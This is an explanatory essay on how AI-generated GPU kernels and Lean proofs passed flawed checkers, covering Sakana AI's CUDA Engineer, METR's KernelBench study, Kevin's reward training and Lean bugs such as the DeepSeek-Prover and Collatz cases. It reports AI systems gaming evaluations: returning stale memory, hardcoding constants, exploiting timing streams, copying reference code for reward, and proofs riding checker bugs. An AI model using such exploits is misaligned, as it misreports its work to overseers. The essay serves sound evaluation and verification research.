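*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a system that Sakana AI announced on 20 February 2025. The system turns PyTorch code into code for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, in four stages. In the first stage, a language model rewrites the PyTorch module as a function that takes all its parameters as explicit inputs. In the second, a model translates this function into a GPU kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or produces wrong results, the model is given a summary of the errors and tries again.

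The third stage is an evolutionary search for speed. In each of ten generations, a group of language models writes four new candidates, for a total of 40 per task. The prompt includes up to five earlier candidates that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. In the fourth stage, the system adds the most relevant GPU kernels from an archive of other tasks to the prompt as examples. An exploit that looks correct and very fast could therefore spread within a task through the third stage and between tasks through the fourth.

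The system produced a GPU kernel at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186 and 1.34x on all 250. For 149 tasks it also matched or beat the code from PyTorch's own compiler. Each kernel cost about $15 in model fees. The speedups were useful but unspectacular, and the headline numbers were much larger. The paper reports speedups of 50x or more for a few operations. On the project page, Lange and colleagues give 381x for a normalisation step and 147x for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the announcement put the gain at 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations.

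The median and the headline speedups can be wrong independently of each other. Deleting the ten largest results from a list of 186 would move the median only five places down the list, so the 1.52x median could stay almost the same even if every headline speedup were false.

### The memory exploit

The exploit depends on how PyTorch manages a GPU's memory. When a program no longer needs an array, PyTorch marks its block of memory as free but doesn't erase the numbers in it. The next request for an array of the same size may get the same block. If the request uses `torch.empty`, which reserves memory without clearing it, the old numbers are still there.

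Suppose the task is to double the numbers (1, 2, 3). The harness first runs the reference, which writes (2, 4, 6) into memory. PyTorch then frees a block that holds these numbers. The candidate requests space for three output numbers, receives that block, and returns it without computing anything. The harness compares (2, 4, 6) with (2, 4, 6) and accepts the candidate. The candidate's running time is close to zero, so its measured speedup is very large.

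The harness keeps its own copy of the right answer for the comparison, so the exploit works only if freed memory holds a second copy. The triangular task suggests how one can arise. Its reference multiplies two lower triangular matrices and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. That product is already lower triangular, so the second step changes nothing, and the intermediate array that PyTorch frees contains the complete answer.

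Outside readers found the problem within about a day. They ran the two programs in both orders, and the candidate passed only when PyTorch ran first, because otherwise there was no answer in memory for it to return. One GPU kernel with a claimed speedup of 150x, apparently the triangular one, was actually three times slower than PyTorch, so the claim was too high by a factor of about 450. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who had found that the original code was "wrong in [a] subtle way".

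Sakana AI apologised and admitted, in a statement that Halfacree reproduces, that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that it could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said that it had made the harness more robust and would revise the paper. In a revised copy, Lange and colleagues credit the X user @main_horse with helping to identify the exploit and put its extent at "a small percentage of cases". Neither text gives a count. David Ha, Sakana AI's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the real gain was closer to 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x, which is consistent with the paper's medians but not with the announcement.

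Other teams came across the same gap. METR published its KernelBench results on 14 February, six days before Sakana AI's announcement. While inspecting solutions by hand, its researchers removed one that was "way too fast". They believed that `torch.empty` had given it memory that held the correct reference solution.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found the gap while training a language model to write GPU kernels. They point out that a candidate need not be empty to benefit. If it correctly computes only part of the output, the reference's old answer fills in the rest. They fixed this by running the candidate before the reference. This adds little computation and removes the source of the answer, but it seems to need new random inputs for every trial. If a harness repeated a trial with the same inputs, the reference's answer from the first trial could still be in memory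 when the candidate ran again.

### Tasks that need little or no work

Changing the order of the programs doesn't fix tasks whose answer hardly depends on the input. METR gives the example of a task that applies softmax to a list of numbers and then averages the results. Softmax turns any list into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the average of *n* of them is always 1/*n*. A candidate can return this constant without reading its input.

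Small outputs cause a similar problem. If softmax runs over 10,000 typical random numbers, all the outputs are below 0.01 and most are near 0.0001, so an array of zeros is within the harness's tolerance of 0.01.

METR screened for these problems by removing tasks whose outputs were all between −0.01 and 0.01, barely changed with the random seed, or were nearly uniform along one axis of the array. It repaired other tasks by varying the model's weights or the spread of its inputs. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, had kept that state between calls, so METR changed them to take it as an input. The filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks, and METR warned that some of the remaining ones were probably still flawed.

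The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* puts METR's count at 43 and takes a different approach. It replaces a task only if the task cannot be repaired, and it keeps some unusual or redundant operations that METR had flagged because real programs contain them too. In one group of tasks, a softmax came after an average that had left only one number. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so v0.1 changes the order of the operations. It also makes the recurrent networks take their state as an explicit input and return it as an output.

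The original tasks also have only one input setting each, with fixed array shapes. A candidate can be correct and fast for a matrix of one size and fail or slow down for another. This isn't always a fault, since some real applications use only one shape, as METR notes, but a KernelBench speedup may not carry over to other uses. Version 0.1 allows tests with five types of random numbers, some of which produce more extreme values, but normally distributed inputs remain the default.

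### Timing and unused code

A candidate can also compute the right answer but record a falsely short runtime. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams. If the timer measures only one stream and the candidate does its work on another, the timer can stop while the GPU is still computing. By the time the harness compares the outputs, the work is finished and the answer is correct. METR removed 17 solutions that used additional streams because it could not measure them reliably. Some of these may have been legitimate attempts to run operations in parallel, which is what streams are for.

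Another kind of false speedup comes from doing the work before timing starts. Suiche's *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes a submission to a GPU programming contest that took 1.203 milliseconds (ms) for a matrix calculation. It passed every numerical check and the measurement was real, but the program returned a stored result that it had computed before the timed interval. The fastest version that computed its answer within the interval took 29.932 ms, about 25 times as long.

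Very short tasks distort the measurement even without an exploit. Starting a GPU kernel takes a few microseconds, however little it does. In the original KernelBench, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero took only 0.013 ms, so this fixed startup time hid much of the difference between good and bad code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the inputs until the same operation took 6.97 ms, and aimed for 1 to 15 ms on all the tasks in the first two levels. If starting a GPU kernel takes 0.005 ms, a kernel that does nothing would have shown a speedup of 2.6x on the old task and about 1,400x on the new one. The larger speedup is much easier to notice, but a search that selects by speed is also more certain to keep the kernel that produced it.

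Some candidates avoid writing a GPU kernel at all. A model may call PyTorch's own operations, or write a GPU kernel that its program never uses. The result is correct and about as fast as the reference, so the speedup is real but tells nothing about whether the model can write GPU kernels. For Baronio and colleagues this was a serious problem in training. They rewarded each correct candidate with

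$$0.3+\text{speedup}.$$

Under this rule, a copy of the PyTorch reference earned a reward of 1.3, while a correct GPU kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed earned 0.8. A small 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference, inherited its code, or wrote a broken GPU kernel that fell back to PyTorch when it failed. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a task is too hard for the model, such hacks can be the only outputs that earn a reward, so training reinforces them. Similarly, when a model is sampled many times on a problem it can't solve, hacks can be the only outputs that pass the evaluator.

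They moved to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters and gave no reward to any program that contained certain PyTorch functions or Python's error-handling keywords. Until they made the checks stricter, the model still exploited tasks with several operations by rewriting the simple ones and leaving the computationally demanding one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

### The revised results

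In September 2025, Sakana AI's researchers published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which they ran an updated system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x after they excluded tasks they considered contaminated. They write that the larger speedups came mostly from loopholes in KernelBench, and that false speedups reached 50x to 120x.

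The new system's 1.49x speedup does not show that February's 1.52x result held up. The new system used newer language models and was tested on a different set of tasks, and one number is an average while the other is a median over successful tasks only.

| Experiment | Tasks | Measure | Speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues, February 2025 | all 250 | median | 1.34x |
| Lange and colleagues, February 2025 | the 186 at least as fast as PyTorch | median | 1.52x |
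| METR, February 2025 | 205 filtered and 14 new | geometric mean, best of all models | 2.01x |
| Lange and colleagues, September 2025 | 200 | average | 3.13x |
| Lange and colleagues, September 2025 | those of the 200 not contaminated | average | 1.49x |

The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x comes from removing tasks, so it also doesn't measure the effect of the memory exploit, which is a fault in the harness that could affect any task. How much of the February result depended on recycled memory remains unknown.

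Not everything that Lange and colleagues removed is an exploit in the ordinary sense. Their appendix lists 88 of the 200 tasks as compromised. If the two figures are simple averages over all tasks, the flagged tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2x. About 60 of the 88 are on the list only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the reference to be inefficient or to contain redundant steps. The other flagged tasks have small, uniform or nearly constant outputs.

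The appendix shows two GPU kernels that illustrate the difference. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix, with a speedup of 51x. The PyTorch reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and does a full matrix multiplication, while the kernel multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number. The kernel is correct for every input and much faster than the reference, but a competent programmer would have got most of the gain by rewriting one line of PyTorch. The speedup is real for someone who wants the slow code to run faster, but it is poor evidence of skill in writing GPU kernels.

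The other candidate reached a 124x speedup on a task that starts with a slow convolution and ends with a softmax over a single number, followed by two simple operations. That softmax is always 1, so the output is the same constant for every input. The candidate's code writes this constant directly. It also contains loops that look like a complete convolution to someone skimming the code, but it never uses their result, and a compiler will normally delete calculations that don't affect the output.

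To avoid these problems, Lange and colleagues built their own benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each candidate with several sets of starting weights and input settings, measures running time in more than one way, and takes its tasks from real networks such as an image classifier and the language model Llama. It also includes the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to change a network's weights. The best speedups were about 2.5x in the forward pass and smaller in the backward pass.

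Even these results did not always carry over to new input shapes. The advantage shrank for two simple operations but held for a block of the image classifier. The researchers also added language models that screen candidates for errors before the GPU runs them. These models recognised incorrect kernels with an accuracy of 73% to 82%, depending on the type of error. The screening saves computing time, but it is too inaccurate to replace a sound test.

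### Checking a speedup against the hardware

A GPU can carry out only so many operations and move only so much data per second. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends using these limits to rule out impossible results. Its example is multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100.

Each of the 4096² numbers in the result requires 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is

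$$2\times4096^3\approx137\text{ billion operations.}$$

The H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. The GPU must also read two matrices and write a third. At two bytes per number, the three matrices total about 100 million bytes, which take about 0.03 ms to move at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the minimum running time is the longer of the two, 0.138 ms. If a candidate appears to run faster than that, something is wrong. Real programs don't use the hardware perfectly, so even a result close to the limit should be checked.

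A similar calculation would have cast doubt on the 147x for triangular matrices. Skipping all the multiplications by zero allows a speedup of about 6x over a full product. Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to the H100's fastest 16-bit units could multiply that by another 15 to 20. Together these allow roughly 100x, but only if the program uses the hardware perfectly. Lange and colleagues themselves write that matrix multiplication was hard to speed up because PyTorch uses highly optimised code, and that the language models struggled to use the H100's special matrix units.

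The reported 51x speedup for the diagonal matrix is also plausible. For 4096 by 4096 matrices of 32-bit numbers, a full product takes at least 2 ms at the H100's ordinary speed of about 67 trillion operations per second. The shortcut only has to read one matrix and write another, which takes about 0.04 ms, roughly 50 times less.

These examples also show what the check can miss. The limit must be based on the least work that solves the task, not the work the reference does, or the check will reject legitimate shortcuts. If a task's output is constant, the least work is writing the constant, so the check doesn't flag a candidate that does only that. It also misses exploits that still do much of the work. A candidate that computes half of a matrix and takes the other half from old data in memory might run twice as fast and remain well within the limit. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab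 says new exploits kept appearing after it patched the known ones, and advises inspecting any output with a high score.

### Loophole-finding or careless benchmarking

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, presents the Sakana AI case as reward hacking, in which an AI system found a way to cheat its evaluation, and Sakana AI described it in much the same way. On this view the search is the main cause, and it does explain why the false results were so prominent. The archive that Lange and colleagues released contains 30,615 candidates, of which 17,481 passed the correctness check. In a random sample of these, a few that returned old memory would have been harmless. But the system kept the fastest candidate for each task, and the announcement featured the fastest tasks, so two rounds of selection made the exploits prominent. This reading also explains why METR and the Kevin team encountered the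 same gap with different models and methods.

Others saw mainly careless benchmarking. Beyer pointed out that Sakana AI had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and think. According to Halfacree, Sakana AI had also thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, essentially the exploit that outsiders later found. The paper cites METR's study and acknowledges that METR had filtered out trivial and abnormal tasks, but keeps all 250 tasks so that its results would be comparable with KernelBench's. Sakana AI checked its top GPU kernels for accuracy and for trivial code, but the checks evidently missed the exploit. METR's search turned up the same kind of result and METR removed it, so Sakana AI's numbers reached the public because of carelessness rather than the search itself.

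The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. It doesn't support the idea that the system set out to cheat. Ordinary GPU kernels often use `torch.empty` because there is no need to clear memory that a program is about to overwrite. A sound harness would reject a kernel that mistakenly left some of its output unwritten. KernelBench's harness could instead supply the missing numbers from the reference and record the mistake as a speedup. Beyer's description of subtly wrong code fits this explanation. A model could also have written such code on purpose, but the exploit doesn't require intent.

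The case is weaker evidence that *more* sampling produces more exploits, because some of the loopholes were easy enough to find with a handful of samples. Some of the largest speedups in the paper appeared before the evolutionary search began. In the translation stage, where each model had at most ten attempts per task and the prompt did not ask for speed, DeepSeek-R1 produced GPU kernels with speedups of 112x and 59x. The September paper lists both tasks as compromised because their outputs barely depend on the input.

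METR searched more heavily than Sakana AI, with 300 attempts per task for most models, and its agent built on earlier attempts with high speedups. After filtering the tasks, its researchers reported only one result from recycled memory and 17 solutions with additional streams. The highest remaining speedup was 30x. They had also replaced KernelBench's timing code with a standard tool, so the low number of exploits may be due to better evaluation rather than a lack of exploits to find.

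The number of samples could still matter a great deal when a mistake is rare. If, to use an invented rate, one candidate in a thousand left its output unwritten and passed because of old data left in memory, 40 independent samples per task would include at least one such candidate on about ten of the 250 tasks, and selection by speed would pick it nearly every time. That would fit Sakana AI's phrase "a small percentage of cases". Neither Sakana AI nor METR reported how the number of exploits changed with the number of samples.

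## False proofs and false constructions accepted by mathematical checkers

A computer can check every step of a formal proof. This test is much stricter than KernelBench's, which judges a program by its outputs on a few random inputs and so can pass programs that do little or no work. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat a proof checker as an evaluator without false positives. False and unfinished proofs have still passed such checks. The fault was usually in the software around the checker or in the statement to be proved, but in July 2026 a bug in the checker itself let through a false proof about a famous open problem.

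### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these cases involve Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A Lean theorem starts with its statement, for example that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all natural numbers *a* and *b*. The proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "treat these two cases separately". Lean's front end turns the statement and the tactics into an explicit proof, in which every step applies a logical rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The *proof kernel*, a much smaller program, then checks the explicit proof.

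This arrangement lets people write new tactics without risking the correctness of the mathematics. If a buggy tactic produces an invalid step, the proof kernel should reject the result.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three: two statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from anything that isn't empty, and equivalent objects become equal when grouped into classes. Users can declare more axioms, including false ones. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, called `sorry`. The front end translates it into an axiom that proves anything, so the proof kernel accepts the theorem, but Lean warns the user that the proof is incomplete.

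If Lean's kernel accepts a proof that uses only the three standard axioms, and the kernel has no relevant bug, then the formal statement follows from those axioms. But Lean can't check whether the statement means what its reader thinks it means.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks of increasing strictness.

| Check | How it works | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
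| Blue ticks in the editor | Lean shows that the proof kernel accepted the theorem | Unfinished proofs and faulty tactics |
| `#print axioms` | Lean lists every axiom behind the theorem, including those used by earlier theorems | Placeholders in earlier theorems and added axioms |
| lean4checker | A separate program runs the stored proofs through the proof kernel again | Theorems that a tactic stored without a check |
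| Comparator | A tool rechecks the proof outside the reach of its code and compares the statement with a trusted copy | Malicious code and altered statements |

The ticks are enough for someone checking their own honest work. But the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attacks, and recommends checking such proofs with Comparator.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing theorem

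In late April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. It set a record by solving 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. DeepSeek drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on PutnamBench and up to 8,192 on the test problems of miniF2F, an easier benchmark, and counted a problem as solved if any sample passed.

Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) found the flaw within a day, in a discussion on Lean's online forum titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. Wang Jingting noticed that both Putnam proofs in the appendix of DeepSeek's paper used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing. Jason Rute added that one proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete.

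The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. If it finds none, it fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean normally gives a warning. Lean also sorts types into numbered levels to prevent paradoxes. According to Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, no warning appeared for the faulty proofs because they combined `apply?` with a jump between levels. A bug in the front end then made Lean drop the theorem without reporting the placeholder, adding the theorem to its list of proved results, or sending it to the proof kernel. DeepSeek's harness apparently relied on Lean's messages and counted a proof as passing if there were no errors or warnings.

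The affected miniF2F problem asks for a proof that *n* non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least *n*. For example, 4 and 1/4 add up to 4.25, which is more than 2. The result follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The model stated this inequality as an intermediate step but wrote `apply?` in place of a proof of it, so the difficult part of the proof was missing.

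Rute counted at least three affected proofs: this one and two Putnam solutions from a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The effect on miniF2F was slight, since only one of the solutions DeepSeek released contained `apply?`, and it was for a validation problem rather than a test problem. The PutnamBench solutions were not yet public, and George Tsoukalas, who runs that leaderboard, had started to verify them individually.

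Rute also worked out which checks would have caught the bug. An ordinary build would have missed it. So would lean4checker, which rechecks the theorems that Lean has stored, because Lean had never stored this one. The command `#print axioms` would have exposed the bug, though not in the intended way, by failing to find the theorem. (Rute first thought this command would miss the problem too, because of a separate bug in a newer version of Lean.) Comparing the submitted theorems with the list of problems should also have worked, because one would have been missing.

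Forum members disagreed about the model's part in this. Rute first described an AI agent that had found and exploited a very subtle bug in Lean, and later apologised for being too sensational. Patrick Massot mainly blamed DeepSeek's pipeline, which never checked that the proof kernel had accepted anything. Thomas Zhu doubted that the model had set out to exploit the bug, and pointed out that in reinforcement learning a model only has to write `apply?` once to discover that it earns a reward. Rute found it suspicious that DeepSeek's paper described the conversion behind the level jump as common in the smaller model's proofs. But although the bug could be used to prove anything, it was exploited in just one miniF2F solution, which looks more like occasional luck than a settled strategy.

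The budgets were large enough for a rare exploit to appear by chance. On a problem the model can't solve, an exploit that turns up once in 10,000 samples has a 56% chance of appearing within 8,192. How often a single sample used the trick is unknown.

Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but the front end can mislead in other ways. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue ticks beside it. The security company found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string, not in the proof kernel.

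Added axioms are a simpler route to a false pass. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that if a benchmark file declares a theorem's conclusion as an axiom, a prover can just cite it. They also warn about a tactic called `native_decide`, which runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer through an axiom. This saves time on long calculations, but a compiler bug can let a false theorem pass. Known bugs have produced proofs of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true, and anything can be proved from False. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each such calculation, so a harness that allows only the three standard axioms rejects proofs that use the tactic.

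### Statements that don't say what they should

Misformalisation can make a theorem harder or easier than intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that makes the theorem harder. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The formal statement is then false, so it has no valid proof. A benchmark with such statements accidentally contains unsolvable problems like those in the earlier table, where anything that passes is an exploit.

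Contradictory assumptions have the opposite effect. Suppose a problem concerns a sequence that repeats every *N* steps, where *N* is the smallest such number. For 1, 2, 1, 2, …, *N* is 2. A formal version might say:

- *N* is greater than zero.
- The sequence repeats every *N* steps.
- For every natural number *M* smaller than *N*, the sequence does not repeat every *M* steps.

The third condition looks right but includes *M* = 0. Moving zero steps along a sequence changes nothing, so every sequence "repeats every 0 steps", and no sequence meets all three conditions. Anything the theorem claims about such sequences is therefore vacuously true. A prover can derive the contradiction in a line or two without doing any combinatorics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a fault of this type in an earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. One theorem's condition that a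 period be minimal contradicted something Lean could prove automatically, which made the theorem trivial.

A competent prover will find an exploit this easy in its first few attempts, so more sampling makes little difference. The exploit can still account for most of the accepted answers on a difficult benchmark, where genuine proofs are rare.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests for contradictory assumptions by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and running the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The test doesn't flag an ordinary proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that the original conclusion is false and so stops working when the conclusion is replaced. The researchers added the test after working on a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions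 used in optics. They had translated the formal statement back into ordinary language and judged it faithful, but two of its assumptions could not both hold. The test won't find a missing condition or a wrong definition if the assumptions are consistent.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a formal certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions conflict. These numbers don't give an error rate, because many versions share the same problems and a warning can be a false alarm. Lean's arithmetic caused many of the warnings. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 and 2/0 both equal 0, so a formula that looks ordinary can mean something unexpected.

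Some problems were wrong before anyone formalised them. One problem in DeepSeek's own benchmark, ProverBench, concerns whole-number solutions of

$$x^2+y^2-1=4xy.$$

The problem gives the equation $x+u\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$ for the solutions, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. But *x* = 1, *y* = 4 is a solution with *u* = 2, and $1+2\sqrt3$ is not a power of $2+\sqrt3$. The equation has *x* and *u* swapped.

Errors of these kinds push benchmark scores both up and down. Rute suspected that miniF2F had more false problems than trivially true ones, and that correcting it might therefore raise a model's score.

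#### Research results

Lean users can usually read a competition problem and tell whether its formal version is right. This is harder in research mathematics, because a statement may depend on concepts that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't define. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its main theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, there was no known careful check of the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

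Xena calls the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that these definitions are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The argument is weaker for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, such as a definition so broad that it includes groups that don't belong.

The theorem that Lean has checked may also not be the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper announces a proof, with no restrictions, of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem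 open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, so Lean has checked the corollary but not the manuscript's proof of the full conjecture.

Even when the code for a proof is complete, someone has to run it to check the proof. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, Xena's author tried to compile it and ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

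Xena recommends asking four questions before trusting a result that someone says they have "checked in Lean". They are whether the formal statement matches the claim, and whether the file compiles, uses only the stated axioms, and passes a second proof kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies these questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six proof kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. On this one small website, the errors were in the descriptions rather than the proofs.

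### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no placeholder, and it passed both Lean's official proof kernel and nanoda, an independent one.

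Kumar made the file with the help of AI and published it on purpose to exploit a bug. It shows that a checker can accept a false proof, but not how often sampling would find one, because the file didn't come from a system that sampled proofs until one passed.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the fault. De Moura is Lean's chief architect. In Lean one can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions are nested, like that of a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested definition, the proof kernel writes out a simpler helper type with the list unpacked. But a container such as a list can also have a parameter that none of its contents use. That parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the proof kernel never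 checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and go on to prove False, from which the "disproof" of Collatz follows as easily as anything else.

Lean's front end does check that spot and would have rejected the expression. Kumar's file bypassed the front end by using a metaprogram (code that extends Lean) to send the definition directly to the proof kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura replied that the proof kernel has to reject invalid definitions by itself, because an attacker can always bypass the front end.

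Nanoda doesn't have the same bug, but it failed to check a name in the instruction that extracts one component from a larger object. The part of Kumar's proof that Lean's proof kernel didn't inspect contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developer had fixed this bug a week before the Lean report, so only an older version accepted the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

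On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it that day in version 4.32.2. Six days earlier they had fixed a different proof-kernel bug, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the Collatz bug, that bug didn't affect Comparator, because exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the proof kernel.

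After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's proof kernel. It found several, and the developers fixed them all.

### Comparator and independent proof kernels

A DeepSeek-style failure is possible because the same process runs the candidate's code and reports whether the proof passed. Comparator separates these two steps. A person or trusted program first writes a challenge file with the correct theorem statement and a placeholder for the proof. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, where malicious code should do no harm, and exports the explicit proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that a proof kernel accepts it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, nanoda can serve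 as an additional check.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator doesn't address DeepSeek's `apply?` bug. That seems too pessimistic. Lean had dropped the theorem, so Comparator should have found nothing in the export to match with the challenge file.

Comparator alone couldn't stop the Collatz proof, because the invalid definition survived the export and reached the faulty proof kernel. The Lean Language Reference notes that several other bugs from that period also get past Comparator unless it runs an external checker as well. An external checker helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to those in the official proof kernel. If a random candidate had an independent one-in-a-million chance of fooling each, it would fool both once in a trillion times. But Kumar's file shows that someone who knows about both bugs can combine them on purpose. A search that gets separate feedback from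 each checker could also find two exploits one at a time, as evolutionary search did with the two-step exploit in the earlier example.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, acknowledges that it too has had bugs that could let false proofs through, but says he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He compares these checkers to a spare car towed behind your own that also won't start when yours breaks down. Isabelle doesn't need to store whole proofs for rechecking, because its programming language lets only the approved rules of inference create a theorem.

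Two days later, de Moura partly answered Paulson in a report that nanoda had caught all the bugs Selsam found in Lean's proof kernel. Someone had gone looking for those bugs, and they had not fooled anybody into accepting a false theorem, so Paulson's observation still holds in a narrow sense. But a prover optimized to pass the checker might find bugs of this kind, and nanoda would have rejected the resulting proofs.

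A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of False through a mistake in its own algorithm. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, which is slightly circular, but a bug in that kernel would invalidate the result only if this particular proof happened to rely on it. Bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still matter, so Breitner had AI translate it into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

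Since version 4.35.0, a single command can recheck a project with the official proof kernel, and a stricter setting also runs the checkers nanoda, con-leche, the Rust version and lean4lean. De Moura acknowledges that the method doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it. Breitner (2026) describes this in *Riemann con leche* and says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. Rute (2025) had also called such tricks rare. DeepSeek's three proofs benefited from a Lean bug without anyone asking for this, but the bug was in the front end and the model may not have been trying to use it.

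### A wager on expert review

After the Collatz case, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether something worse would happen within a year. One of them wins if an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, attracts enough attention for at least two experienced Lean programmers to discuss it, and turns out to be flawed. The flaw can come from a subtle misstatement or a bug, and the experts must need at least 48 hours to discover it. That bettor says Kumar's file would not qualify because everyone who reviewed it could see that it was a cheat.

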